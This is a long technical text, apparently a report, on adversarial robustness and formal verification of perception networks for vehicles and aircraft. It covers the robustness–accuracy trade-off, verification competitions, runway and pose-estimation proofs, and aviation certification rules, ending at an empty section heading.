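In the best-known theoretical argument, Tsipras and colleagues constructed data on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1.

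With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is hardly better than a coin toss. The average of all 10,000 has the right sign more than 99% of the time, because averaging reduces the random scatter to 0.01, a third of the mean. If p is 0.95, a classifier that relies on this average is more accurate than one that relies on the strong feature.

Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Shifting each weak feature by this amount moves its mean from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, so the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The attacker cannot flip the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a nominal accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has

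robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% nominal accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% nominal accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% nominal accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The 19% figure comes from cases where the strong feature contradicts the weak ones. On ordinary data, these conflicts make up about 5% of cases, and the weak features are right. A classifier that errs on only 1% of the data can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. Under attack, conflicts that look exactly the same make up 95% of cases, but the strong feature is right. The classifier still follows it in at most a fifth of these conflicts, or 19% of all cases.

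The theorem gives a bound only if p is below 1, so that the strong feature is sometimes wrong, and the attacker can move every weak feature at once by at least 2η, the full distance between the averages of the two classes. Within this model, the bound holds regardless of the training method or the amount of data. Whether it applies to traffic signs depends on whether their images combine strong and weak features in this way.

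### The case against inevitability

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that pictures with different labels in common image collections differ by more than the usual attack limit. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures with different labels differed by at least 0.212 in some brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack limit is 0.031. In a simplified version of ImageNet, the gap was 0.180 and the limit 0.005. Two of the four collections showed this separation only after the researchers removed a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures.

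If all possible images of different classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust. It can assign each input to the class of the nearest possible image, because a change smaller than r never brings an image closer to another class than to its own. The data of Tsipras and colleagues don't meet this condition because they follow normal distributions, which extend without limit, so the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image classification is not intrinsic.

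Their theorem shows that such a classifier exists but gives no practical way to find it, since nobody has the full set of possible images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes a similar point with a family of tasks for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists. A simple learner reaches perfect nominal accuracy on these tasks, but learning to be robust takes more data. Tsipras and colleagues had also anticipated part of the objection, noting that even where a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may rely on fragile cues for their high accuracy and lose accuracy when robust training removes them.

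Training results support the view that methods and data cause at least part of the loss. An adversarially trained network that Yang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones. For the ordinary network, the drop was from 100% to 93.8%. The robust network could fit the training data but generalized less well to new images. When Yang and colleagues combined TRADES with dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, nominal accuracy on photographs of house numbers rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The two could not have risen together if the earlier network had already been at a fundamental limit.

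More data have a similar effect on certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 with and without extra images from an image generator. The generated images raised nominal accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2%, and certified accuracy at a Euclidean limit of 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. Increasing network size alone was less reliable. Without the generated images, a network four times as large as another scored 3.5 points higher on nominal accuracy but 2.6 points lower on certified accuracy at that limit. On a 400-class part of ImageNet, which has more images to learn from, each increase in network width improved both scores.

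Results from 2026 are still mixed. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that improves both nominal and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports greater robustness with a modest loss of nominal accuracy, which it describes as a common trade-off.

The critics have the stronger argument on small changes to benchmark pictures, but it is less clear how far their result extends to roads. At a distance, speed limit signs for 60 and 80 may differ only faintly in a few pixels, which makes the gap between the classes smaller. That gap also does not protect against patches, which can change each pixel by any amount. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security, and that driving depends on a much broader kind of robustness.

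### Current scores

Robust networks still lose ordinary accuracy, even if the loss is avoidable in principle. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary networks. The table combines the most robust networks in that comparison, the newest from 2024, with the best certified results from Hu and colleagues (January 2026).

| Images and network | Change covered | Nominal | Robust | Certified |
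|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best ordinary | none | 99.5% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | Euclidean, 0.50 | 95.5% | 87.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | Euclidean, 0.14 | 92.7% | – | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | Euclidean, 0.42 | 92.7% | – | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, best ordinary | none | 91.0% | – | – |
| ImageNet, most robust | 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | – |
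| ImageNet, LipNeXt | Euclidean, 0.14 | 57.0% | – | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | Euclidean, 1.00 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |

A drop from 99.5% to 93.6% means about thirteen times as many errors on ordinary images. On ImageNet the errors more than double. Part of this gap is unrelated to robustness, because the best ordinary networks use newer designs and sometimes much more training data. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, for adversarial changes of up to 8/255 and 4/255 per pixel value, respectively. The average accuracy of new robust networks on ordinary ImageNet images rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, so the gap is narrowing.

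The number of classes also matters. CIFAR-100 has images the same size as CIFAR-10's, but a hundred classes instead of ten. The most robust network on CIFAR-100 has a nominal accuracy of 75.1%, 21 points below the best ordinary one, while the gap on CIFAR-10 is six points. A sign reader that has to tell dozens of signs apart may therefore lose more accuracy from being made robust than one that only looks for stop signs.

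Networks with proven robustness lose more ordinary accuracy than networks whose robustness has only been tested. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network in tests correctly classifies 87.3% of images under the strongest attacks tried, at a Euclidean limit of 0.50. LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of only 55.8% at the smaller limit of 0.42, and its nominal accuracy is also lower. On ImageNet, its nominal accuracy is 34 points below that of the best ordinary network, and its guarantee covers only very small changes. A Euclidean change of 0.14, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each brightness value by less than a tenth of a step on the 0 to 255 scale.

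### Detectors on roads and runways

Perception components in vehicles mostly have to find objects as well as name them, and their performance is usually measured by average precision. A detector gives every box a confidence score. With a lower threshold for accepting boxes, it finds more objects but also makes more false detections. Average precision summarizes this tradeoff as a number between 0 and 100, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over the classes.

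There is little evidence on how much robust training lowers detectors' average precision, and firm figures for driving are hard to find. Several studies instead measure how well defended detectors perform under attack. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that RobustDet, which applies different weights to genuine and attacked images, scores higher than two adversarially trained detectors on both kinds. It still scores at least 20 mAP points lower on attacked images than on genuine ones. That difference measures its remaining weakness under attack. Measuring the accuracy lost on ordinary images would require comparing it with an undefended detector of the same design.

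Driving studies show more clearly how narrow the protection can be. *AdROD* (2026) compared detectors under attacks on stop signs. Adversarial training on stop signs worked about as well as the paper's own defence, which held the average attack success rate to 2.5%, but adversarial training on images of people protected stop signs far less. In *SABER* (2025), researchers retrained a detector that locates objects around a car in three dimensions, replacing a tenth of its training data with digitally perturbed images. An adversarial object designed against the original detector still substantially lowered the retrained detector's scores when inserted into the scene. So a manufacturer might give up ordinary accuracy for protection against one attack and remain exposed to another. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also found that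 the value of a defence for stop-sign detection depends heavily on the type of attack.

Other work comes closer to measuring the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *ARMOR* (2026) reports average precision with and without attacks, but for cars seen from the air. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) trains Lipschitz networks to label every pixel of a street scene, and shows that a setting in the loss function trades accuracy against robustness, much as β does in TRADES. There is even less evidence for runway detectors. They err by misplacing the runway's corners, not by choosing the wrong class, so scores from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are a poor guide to how much accuracy these detectors would lose.

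For road signs, a single average precision figure would not show whether the lost detections occur at the distances where detection determines whether the car stops. Average attack success rates have the same limitation.

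## What can be proved about a perception network

The certified accuracy of a network such as LipNeXt summarizes thousands of separate proofs, one for each test image. Each proof shows that every input in a given set produces an acceptable output. The set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 2 steps per brightness value, and an acceptable output might be any in which "stop sign" has the highest score. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. It may find one, or it may find a counterexample, which is an input in the set with an unacceptable output. It may also find neither, because it runs out of time or its method is too coarse.

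### A network with two inputs

Take a picture with only two brightness values, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The network has one hidden layer with two units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 0.5)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.12

It classifies a picture as "sign" if the score is positive. The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and is very common in image networks. For the picture (0.5, 0.5), both units are zero and the score is 0.12. The question is whether an attacker who may shift each value by up to 0.1 can change the classification.

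Interval bound propagation gives the quickest estimate. Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so x₁ − 0.5 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and h₁ lies between 0 and 0.1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The lowest score these intervals allow is 0 − 0.2 + 0.12 = −0.08, which doesn't prove that the score stays positive. No picture produces that score, because h₂ reaches 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4, and h₁ is then 0.1, not 0.

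A tighter method keeps track of how both units depend on the same inputs. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines. Over its range, h₂ never rises above 0.5·(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1, the line that joins the two ends of its curve. The unit h₁ never falls below k·(x₁ − 0.5), for any slope k from 0 to 1. With k = 0.5 the terms in x₁ cancel:

score ≥ 0.5·(x₁ − 0.5) − 0.5·(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.5·x₂ − 0.23.

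Since x₂ is at least 0.4, the score is at least −0.03, which is a tighter bound but still not positive. The slope matters, because k = 0 and k = 1 both give −0.08 again. The best verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

Branch-and-bound settles the question by splitting it into cases in which a ReLU is a simple straight line. If x₁ is at most x₂, then h₂ is 0 and the score is at least 0.12. If x₁ is larger, then h₂ is exactly x₁ − x₂, and with k = 1

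score ≥ (x₁ − 0.5) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.12 = x₂ − 0.38,

which is at least 0.02. The score is positive in both cases, so no allowed change alters the answer. With a limit of 0.13 instead of 0.1, the verifier would have found a counterexample: the picture (0.5, 0.37) scores −0.01.

### How the cost grows

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. The example needed one split, but a network with n ReLUs that can switch between zero and a positive value has up to 2ⁿ cases. Verifiers therefore split only where the bounds are too loose.

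*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen verifiers performed on shared sets of problems. One set consists of logic puzzles of a type called 3-SAT, rewritten as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A verifier that ran in polynomial time on every network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time, and no known method does that. The worst case is not typical in practice, and four of the verifiers solved all 100 puzzles.

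The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. Its results on some of the problem sets were:

| Network | Inputs | Questions | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
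| Small object detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers trained for provable robustness, mostly hard cases | 3,072 or more | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, so size alone does not rule out a proof. The number of ReLUs that an allowed change can switch on or off matters more, and a very small change switches few of them. The traffic-sign networks are far smaller, and one of them reads 96% of German test signs correctly, yet the verifier proved nothing about any of them. The detector is a cut-down version of YOLOv2, the older detector in the stop-sign experiments, and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The proofs for this detector show that at least one box still finds the right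 object, but they do not rule out false detections elsewhere in the image.

Undecided cases also make certified accuracies hard to compare. Ladner and colleagues describe two networks trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The narrower one has a nominal accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and the wider one has 85.4% and 60.3%. With 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier left 14.3% of the images undecided for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower. Their true robust accuracies could be as high as 74.6% and 72.6%, so the wider network may be more robust as well as more accurate, despite its lower certified accuracy.

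Verifiers also have bugs. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 questions about two small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. Under the competition's rules, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the organisers of that problem set had already removed most images with counterexamples. ACT had ten results on other problems that were wrong or lacked a counterexample, and α,β-CROWN had one. The competition's organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but a vehicle's computer rounds numbers, so an output very close to the boundary could still change.

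### The set of allowed changes

The same small network can be robust or fragile depending on what the attacker may do to the picture (0.5, 0.5).

| Allowed change | Lowest score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each value by up to 0.1 | 0.02 | stable |
| Each value by up to 0.13 | −0.01 | can change |
| Both values by the same amount, however large | 0.12 | stable |
| First value replaced by anything | 0.12 | stable |
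| Second value replaced by anything | −0.38 | can change |

The third row corresponds to a change in brightness. It can alter the values far more than the faint noise in the second row, but it is harmless here because the two values move together. Haze also changes the values together. A simple model replaces each value x with (1 − t)·x + t·A, where A is the grey of the haze and t is its thickness. Because a single number, t, describes the change, a verifier can divide the range of t into small pieces and produce a proof for each. A proof for noise of up to 2 steps per value would cover only the faintest haze.

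The last two rows correspond to patches. On a real image, the verifier has to let every value under the patch range from 0 to 1 and repeat the proof for each position. A 32 by 32 pixel patch has 37,249 possible positions in a 224 by 224 pixel image.

### A runway classifier and a moving camera

When a camera moves, almost every pixel changes, but a few numbers describe the motion. A separate limit for each pixel would ignore this. Where the edge of a white runway marking crosses a pixel, its value jumps from dark to light, so a limit wide enough to include the motion would also include countless pictures that no camera could take. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, set limits on the motion itself. Their method works for flat objects such as runways, road markings and traffic signs. Two views of a flat surface are related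 by a homography, which moves a point (u₀, v₀) in the first image to

u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃),

with a similar formula for v. The numbers H depend on how the camera moved, and the division produces perspective. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Choose a motion, such as a turn of 0 to 1 degree, and write the numbers H as functions of the angle.
2. For each pixel in the new image, run the formula backwards to find the point it shows in the original, and blend the values of the pixels around that point. This turns the pixel's value into a curve over the angle.
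3. Enclose each curve between straight segments. The program fits them to sampled angles, uses a limit on the curve's steepness to calculate how far it could stray between samples, and moves the segments outwards by that much.
4. Pass the segments to a complete verifier, which looks for an angle at which the network's answer could change.

The researchers, at the aircraft developer Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, tried this on a small network that indicates to a pilot whether a runway is in view. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels to limit the computation needed for the proofs, and left out images in which the runway covered between 1 and 25 pixels. The network detected 161 of 187 runways in the test images and wrongly detected one in 36 of 469 images without a runway. In a sample of images that the network had classified correctly, they could certify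 its answer for only 16% under camera movements of up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% under turns of up to 1 degree. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in about a seven-hundredth of a second.

These percentages are lower bounds, because the straight segments enclose some images that the camera could not produce. The network also had no robust training, although its training images included random rotations and changes of perspective. A traffic-sign network did even worse. The verifier could not certify its answer on any of 100 test images for any of six kinds of motion, of up to 5 degrees or 1 metre, though it ran out of time in 178 of the 600 cases. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases in a problem set on indoor camera motion, with movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

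### Pose estimation with a built-in error bound

Whereas Durand and colleagues verify a network after training, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) design the training and the proof together in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*. They start with a flat object of known shape, such as the markings at the end of a runway, and a camera with known properties. They use these, without any training data, to build a model that computes the black-and-white image the camera would record from any pose. They then use the model's images to train a second network, which estimates the pose from the image.

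To bound the error, they test the trained network on a grid of poses covering the whole operating region, and then limit how much worse it could be between grid points:

error ≤ (δ + η)·(L₁·L₂ + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. L₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. The term δ allows for different poses that produce the same image. This bound is meant to hold for every pose in the region, unlike a proof around a single photograph.

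For runway markings scaled down to 30 by 10 centimetres and seen from 1.2 to 4 metres away, the grid had 5.83 million poses. With η = 50 millimetres, L₁ = 1, L₂ = 0.40 and δ = 0, the bound on position is 70 + 1,963 millimetres, or about 2.03 metres, and the bound on orientation is 31 degrees. A position bound of 2 metres is too large to be useful at a distance of at most 4 metres. Nearly all of it comes from the network's worst error on the grid, so a better proof would hardly lower the bound.

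A comparison with conventional geometry programs, which match known points on the marking to points in the image, shows the trade-off between accuracy and a guarantee. In a test on 10,000 poses, one such program had a median position error of 23 millimetres but returned a usable answer for only 89% of them. The certified network returned an answer for every pose, with a median error of 128 millimetres. The researchers had restricted its weights during training to keep L₂ small.

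The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that L₁ is 1 when, strictly, no finite L₁ exists. A pixel in a black-and-white image flips all at once when an edge crosses it, so an arbitrarily small movement can change the image by a whole pixel. The true worst case between grid points could therefore exceed 2.03 metres. An extended version of the bound allows for a limited number of wrong pixels, even if they are close together. It could cover a small sticker on the marking, but Santa Cruz and colleagues exclude large obstructions and changes of lighting across the scene.

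### Proving that the vehicle stays safe

Whether an error of 2 metres or 20 centimetres is acceptable depends on what the aircraft does with the estimate. Closed-loop verification therefore covers the whole cycle of seeing, steering and moving. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write one cycle as

image = g(state, surroundings)
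estimate = h(image)
command = π(estimate)
next state = f(state, command)

where g is the camera, h the network, π the controller and f the vehicle's motion. The aim is to prove that the state never becomes unsafe, for example that a taxiing aircraft never leaves the taxiway. A single misread image may do no harm, while a run of small errors in the same direction may.

Suppose the aircraft is p metres to the right of the centreline and the network estimates q metres. In each cycle the controller moves the aircraft left by half of q, so its next position is p − q/2. Boeing's requirement for TaxiNet is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, and the next position meets it whenever q is between 2p − 3 and 2p + 3. On the centreline, the network may be wrong by up to 3 metres in either direction. At p = 1.5, its estimate may be anywhere from 0 to 6 metres, so it may overestimate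 the distance by up to 4.5 metres but underestimate it by only 1.5.

This range of harmless estimates is an example of a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines a contract as a set of allowed estimates for each true state that meets two conditions. Conformance means the network's estimate always falls within the set, in every environment covered. Correctness means any estimate within the set keeps the vehicle safe. In the taxiing example, correctness took one line of algebra. Conformance is much harder to show because it concerns every image the camera could record at p. Researchers have mostly checked it on collected data. Miao and colleagues used contracts learned from data to correct a simulated cruise-control system in 45 scenarios that had previously ended unsafely, and the correction made 33 of them safe. They suspect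 that in the other 12 the learned contract did not match the network's behaviour.

A full proof needs a formula for the camera g, and there are two main ways to get one. The first is to train a network, called a generator, to draw what the camera would see, as in the competition's taxiing problem. The inputs to that generator are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two numbers representing variation in the surroundings. Joined to the controller, it forms one network with four inputs instead of thousands, which is why verifiers solve all 60 questions about it. The proofs apply only to images that the generator can draw, and nothing guarantees that these include a tyre mark or a poster. The second way is to derive the images from the geometry of the scene, as in an earlier verification framework for aircraft landing that Santa Cruz and colleagues cite. Methods of this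 kind divide space into regions from which the camera records the same image, or give each pixel an interval of possible values. They avoid the doubt about what a generator can draw but require an exact model of the scene.

Peper and colleagues address the case in which the real surroundings differ from those the proof was based on. They estimate the network's error rates from data, with margins of uncertainty, and calculate the lowest probability of safe operation within those margins. They then use data from the new surroundings to estimate the chance that the margins still hold. This gives a statement such as "with 95% confidence, the system is safe with a probability of at least 99%". They tested the method on two simple simulated tasks, neither of which involved an aircraft. The method also treats the surroundings as random, whereas an attacker chooses them and can keep choosing the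 rare ones in which the network fails.

### From sampled images to the operational design domain

Most proofs about perception cover only the neighbourhood of one image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the operational design domain (ODD) of a vision-based landing function by six geometric parameters, whose ranges form a cone in front of the runway. The ODD also requires clear daylight, distinctive markings and an unobstructed view. If each proof covered 10 centimetres of camera movement, it would take 50,000 proofs to cover a single straight line of 5 kilometres through that cone, for one runway in one light. Certified accuracy on a test set is therefore based on a sample of local guarantees. It estimates how often a proof would succeed on similar images, but does not guarantee the network's behaviour on the images between those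 tested.

Global proofs are possible when the inputs are few and have a plain meaning. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, so an engineer can write a rule for a range of encounters and have a verifier check that it holds for all of them. Three of the thirteen tools settled every ACAS Xu question within a limit of about two minutes per question, whereas the original proofs took up to several days.

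These sets describe physical attacks poorly. A sticker is about eleven times as wide in the image from 4 metres away as from 45, so a proof for one patch size covers only part of the approach. A proof for patches with arbitrary contents covers every printed design of that size, but it is harder to obtain because it must also cover patterns that no printer or camera could reproduce.

The statement about outputs poses a more fundamental problem, because no formula over pixels defines "there is a runway here". If engineers had such a formula, they would have little need for the network. Local proofs avoid the problem by taking a labelled image and requiring the network's answer to stay the same for nearby images. Santa Cruz and colleagues compute the images of one marking of known shape, and closed-loop methods state the requirement in metres from the centreline.

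## How aviation sets the error a system may make

A proof that an aircraft's estimated position is never wrong by more than 2 metres is useful only if someone has decided how large an error is acceptable and how often a larger one may occur. For large aeroplanes, authorities settled most of these questions long before anyone proposed putting neural networks on board. They set the reliability each system needs according to the harm its failure could do.

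### Severity and allowed probability

Section 25.1309 of the US rules for large aeroplanes applies to almost any equipment or system on board, and the European rules, CS-25, have a paragraph with the same number. An applicant lists the failure conditions, which are the ways failures or errors could affect the aeroplane or the people on it, and puts each into a severity class. The class determines how often the condition may occur. The figures below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one acceptable way to show compliance.

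| Class | Typical effect | Allowed frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
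| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added the separate hazardous class to the US rule only in August 2024. EASA had revised its paragraph 25.1309 in October 2003, in the first issue of CS-25, according to a passage of the US rule that NIST reproduces.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That gave a target of one in ten million for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared target proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aeroplane has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

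10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figure of 100 was an assumption. The FAA keeps the resulting values because aeroplanes designed with them, and with the qualitative rules around them, have been acceptably safe in service. It does not treat them as targets for the accident rate, but the actual rate of fatal accidents in commercial aviation is within one or two orders of magnitude of 10⁻⁹, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026).

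When a danger exists only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA applies its limit on catastrophic failures to each flight, so an applicant cannot average the risk over the hours of a long flight. Suppose a landing system fails catastrophically once in 100 million landings, and every flight lasts ten hours. The system averages one failure in a billion flight hours, but its failure rate per flight is ten times the limit of one in a billion.

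These probabilities are also far below any per-image error rate engineers could expect from a network. A network that processes ten images per second produces 36,000 outputs an hour. Even if only one output in a billion were wrong, it would make 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ errors per hour, 36,000 times the limit for catastrophic conditions. The rest of the system therefore has to make a single wrong output harmless.

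### Single failures and design errors

The FAA tells applicants to assume that any single component of an aeroplane may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. It exempts only failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would say simply do not happen, and applicants cannot use a probability calculation to argue that a failure qualifies.

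Several failures count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. This matters for perception because the obvious backup for a camera and its network is a second camera with a copy of the same network. A runway pattern that causes the first network to misread the scene would probably do the same to the second, so the pair would give little protection against a catastrophic error.

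However, a network can misread a runway marking without breaking the way a pump does. The FAA distinguishes failures from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. Errors may cause failures, but a mistake present in every copy of a program has no failure rate that an engineer could measure on a test bench. The FAA also accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex functions, so it instead asks for development assurance, which consists of planned and documented activities meant to find and correct errors. The more severe a malfunction would be, the more rigorous these activities must be.

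Engineers express this rigour as a design assurance level (DAL). The encyclopedia article *AC 25.1309-1* lists five levels, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those with no effect on safety. The overall system design can affect each part's level. In a comment that EASA published, Airbus supported giving credit for a system's architecture but objected to treating level assignment as a safety objective in itself. The level describes how carefully a company developed a component, so "DAL A" does not mean anyone has measured an error rate of 10⁻⁹.

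This approach relies on engineers being able to specify what each part of the software does and trace it to a requirement. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues point out that this does not apply directly to a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data. EASA has drafted separate guidance on how development assurance could work for trained models.

### No credit above the minimum

The FAA counts a design as compliant if the applicant calculates a probability lower than the range in the table. For a function whose failure would be hazardous, a design that fails once in 11 million flight hours passes, and so does one that fails once in a billion. The applicant can't use the second design's extra margin to make up for a shortfall in another failure condition, because each condition has to meet its own limit.

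If a maker uses a more robust but less accurate network and the complete system stays within every limit, section 25.1309 gives the FAA no reason to object that another network would have done better on average. But if the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs takes the system over a limit, a proof about worst-case inputs can't make up for it, because the table has no entry for such a proof.

Meeting the FAA's numerical targets does not guarantee approval, because the agency says a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur. It also applies these targets only to "statistically controllable" hazards, and its definition of external events, which covers gusts, lightning and bird strikes, excludes sabotage. An applicant could therefore meet every target without having considered an attacker.

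The rules allow a system to fail more often if it reports its failures more reliably. If losing a function without warning would be catastrophic, but the crew can cope with a loss they know about, then the combination of a failure and a missed warning must be extremely improbable. If the function fails once in 10,000 hours and an independent monitor misses one failure in 100,000, the probability of an unannounced failure is 10⁻⁹ per hour. With a monitor that missed a tenth as many failures, the function could fail ten times as often and still meet the catastrophic limit, though the announced failures would have to meet the limit for their own class.

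### Landing guidance and its protection level

Satellite navigation has turned this trade into a routine calculation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, has separate requirements for four properties of landing guidance:

- Accuracy is how close the position is to the truth in ordinary use, usually given as the error that 95% of positions stay within.
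- Integrity, as described earlier, is trust in the stated error bound or in a timely warning.
- Continuity is the probability that guidance available at the start of an operation lasts until its end.
- Availability is the share of time in which the guidance meets all its requirements and a pilot can begin to use it.

Older landing guidance follows the same division. An instrument landing system sends two radio beams from the ground, one for direction and one for the angle of descent. The Philippine aviation authority's rules (CAAP, 2023) require beams used for approaches in the poorest visibility to meet a set level of integrity and continuity.

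The table shows ICAO's values for a Category I approach, in which the pilot may descend on instruments to about 200 feet (60 metres) before having to see the runway. The right-hand column gives the minimum performance in the European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024). EGNOS improves GPS positions with corrections from a network of ground stations.

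| Property | ICAO, Category I | EGNOS |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal accuracy (95%) | 16 m | 3 m |
| Vertical accuracy (95%) | 6 to 4 m | 4 m |
| Integrity risk per approach | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Time to alert | 6 s | under 6 s |
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 35 to 10 m | 35 m |
| Risk of interruption per 15 s | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | under 10⁻⁴ in the core area, under 5 × 10⁻⁴ in most of Europe |
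| Availability | 99% to 99.999% | 99% in most of Europe |

The alert limit is the largest error that the operation can tolerate. The receiver cannot measure its actual error without its true position, so it calculates a protection level, a bound that the error should exceed only with a tiny probability. The calculation uses the directions of the satellites in view and estimates broadcast by EGNOS of the error remaining in each satellite's signal and in the correction for the upper atmosphere. The pilot may use the guidance only while the protection level is below the alert limit.

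In a simplified version, the vertical error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A bound that it exceeds once in ten million times is then

vertical protection level = 5.33 · σ.

Four cases with an alert limit of 35 metres show what can happen:

| σ | Protection level | True error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 16 m | 2 m | Guidance continues, rightly |
| 7 m | 37 m | 2 m | The receiver withdraws guidance although the position is good |
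| 3 m | 16 m | 20 m | Guidance continues; the bound is wrong but the error is tolerable |
| 3 m | 16 m | 40 m | Guidance continues with a dangerous error and no warning |

The integrity requirement is meant to make the last case extremely rare, and meeting it means accepting the second case. With σ at 7 metres, the error would exceed 35 metres only about once in 1.7 million times. Nearly every time the receiver withdraws guidance at this setting, the pilot could have used it to land safely. The receiver still withdraws it because the allowed risk is even lower than that, and the receiver cannot identify the dangerous occasions from the signal.

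### What aviation gave up for integrity

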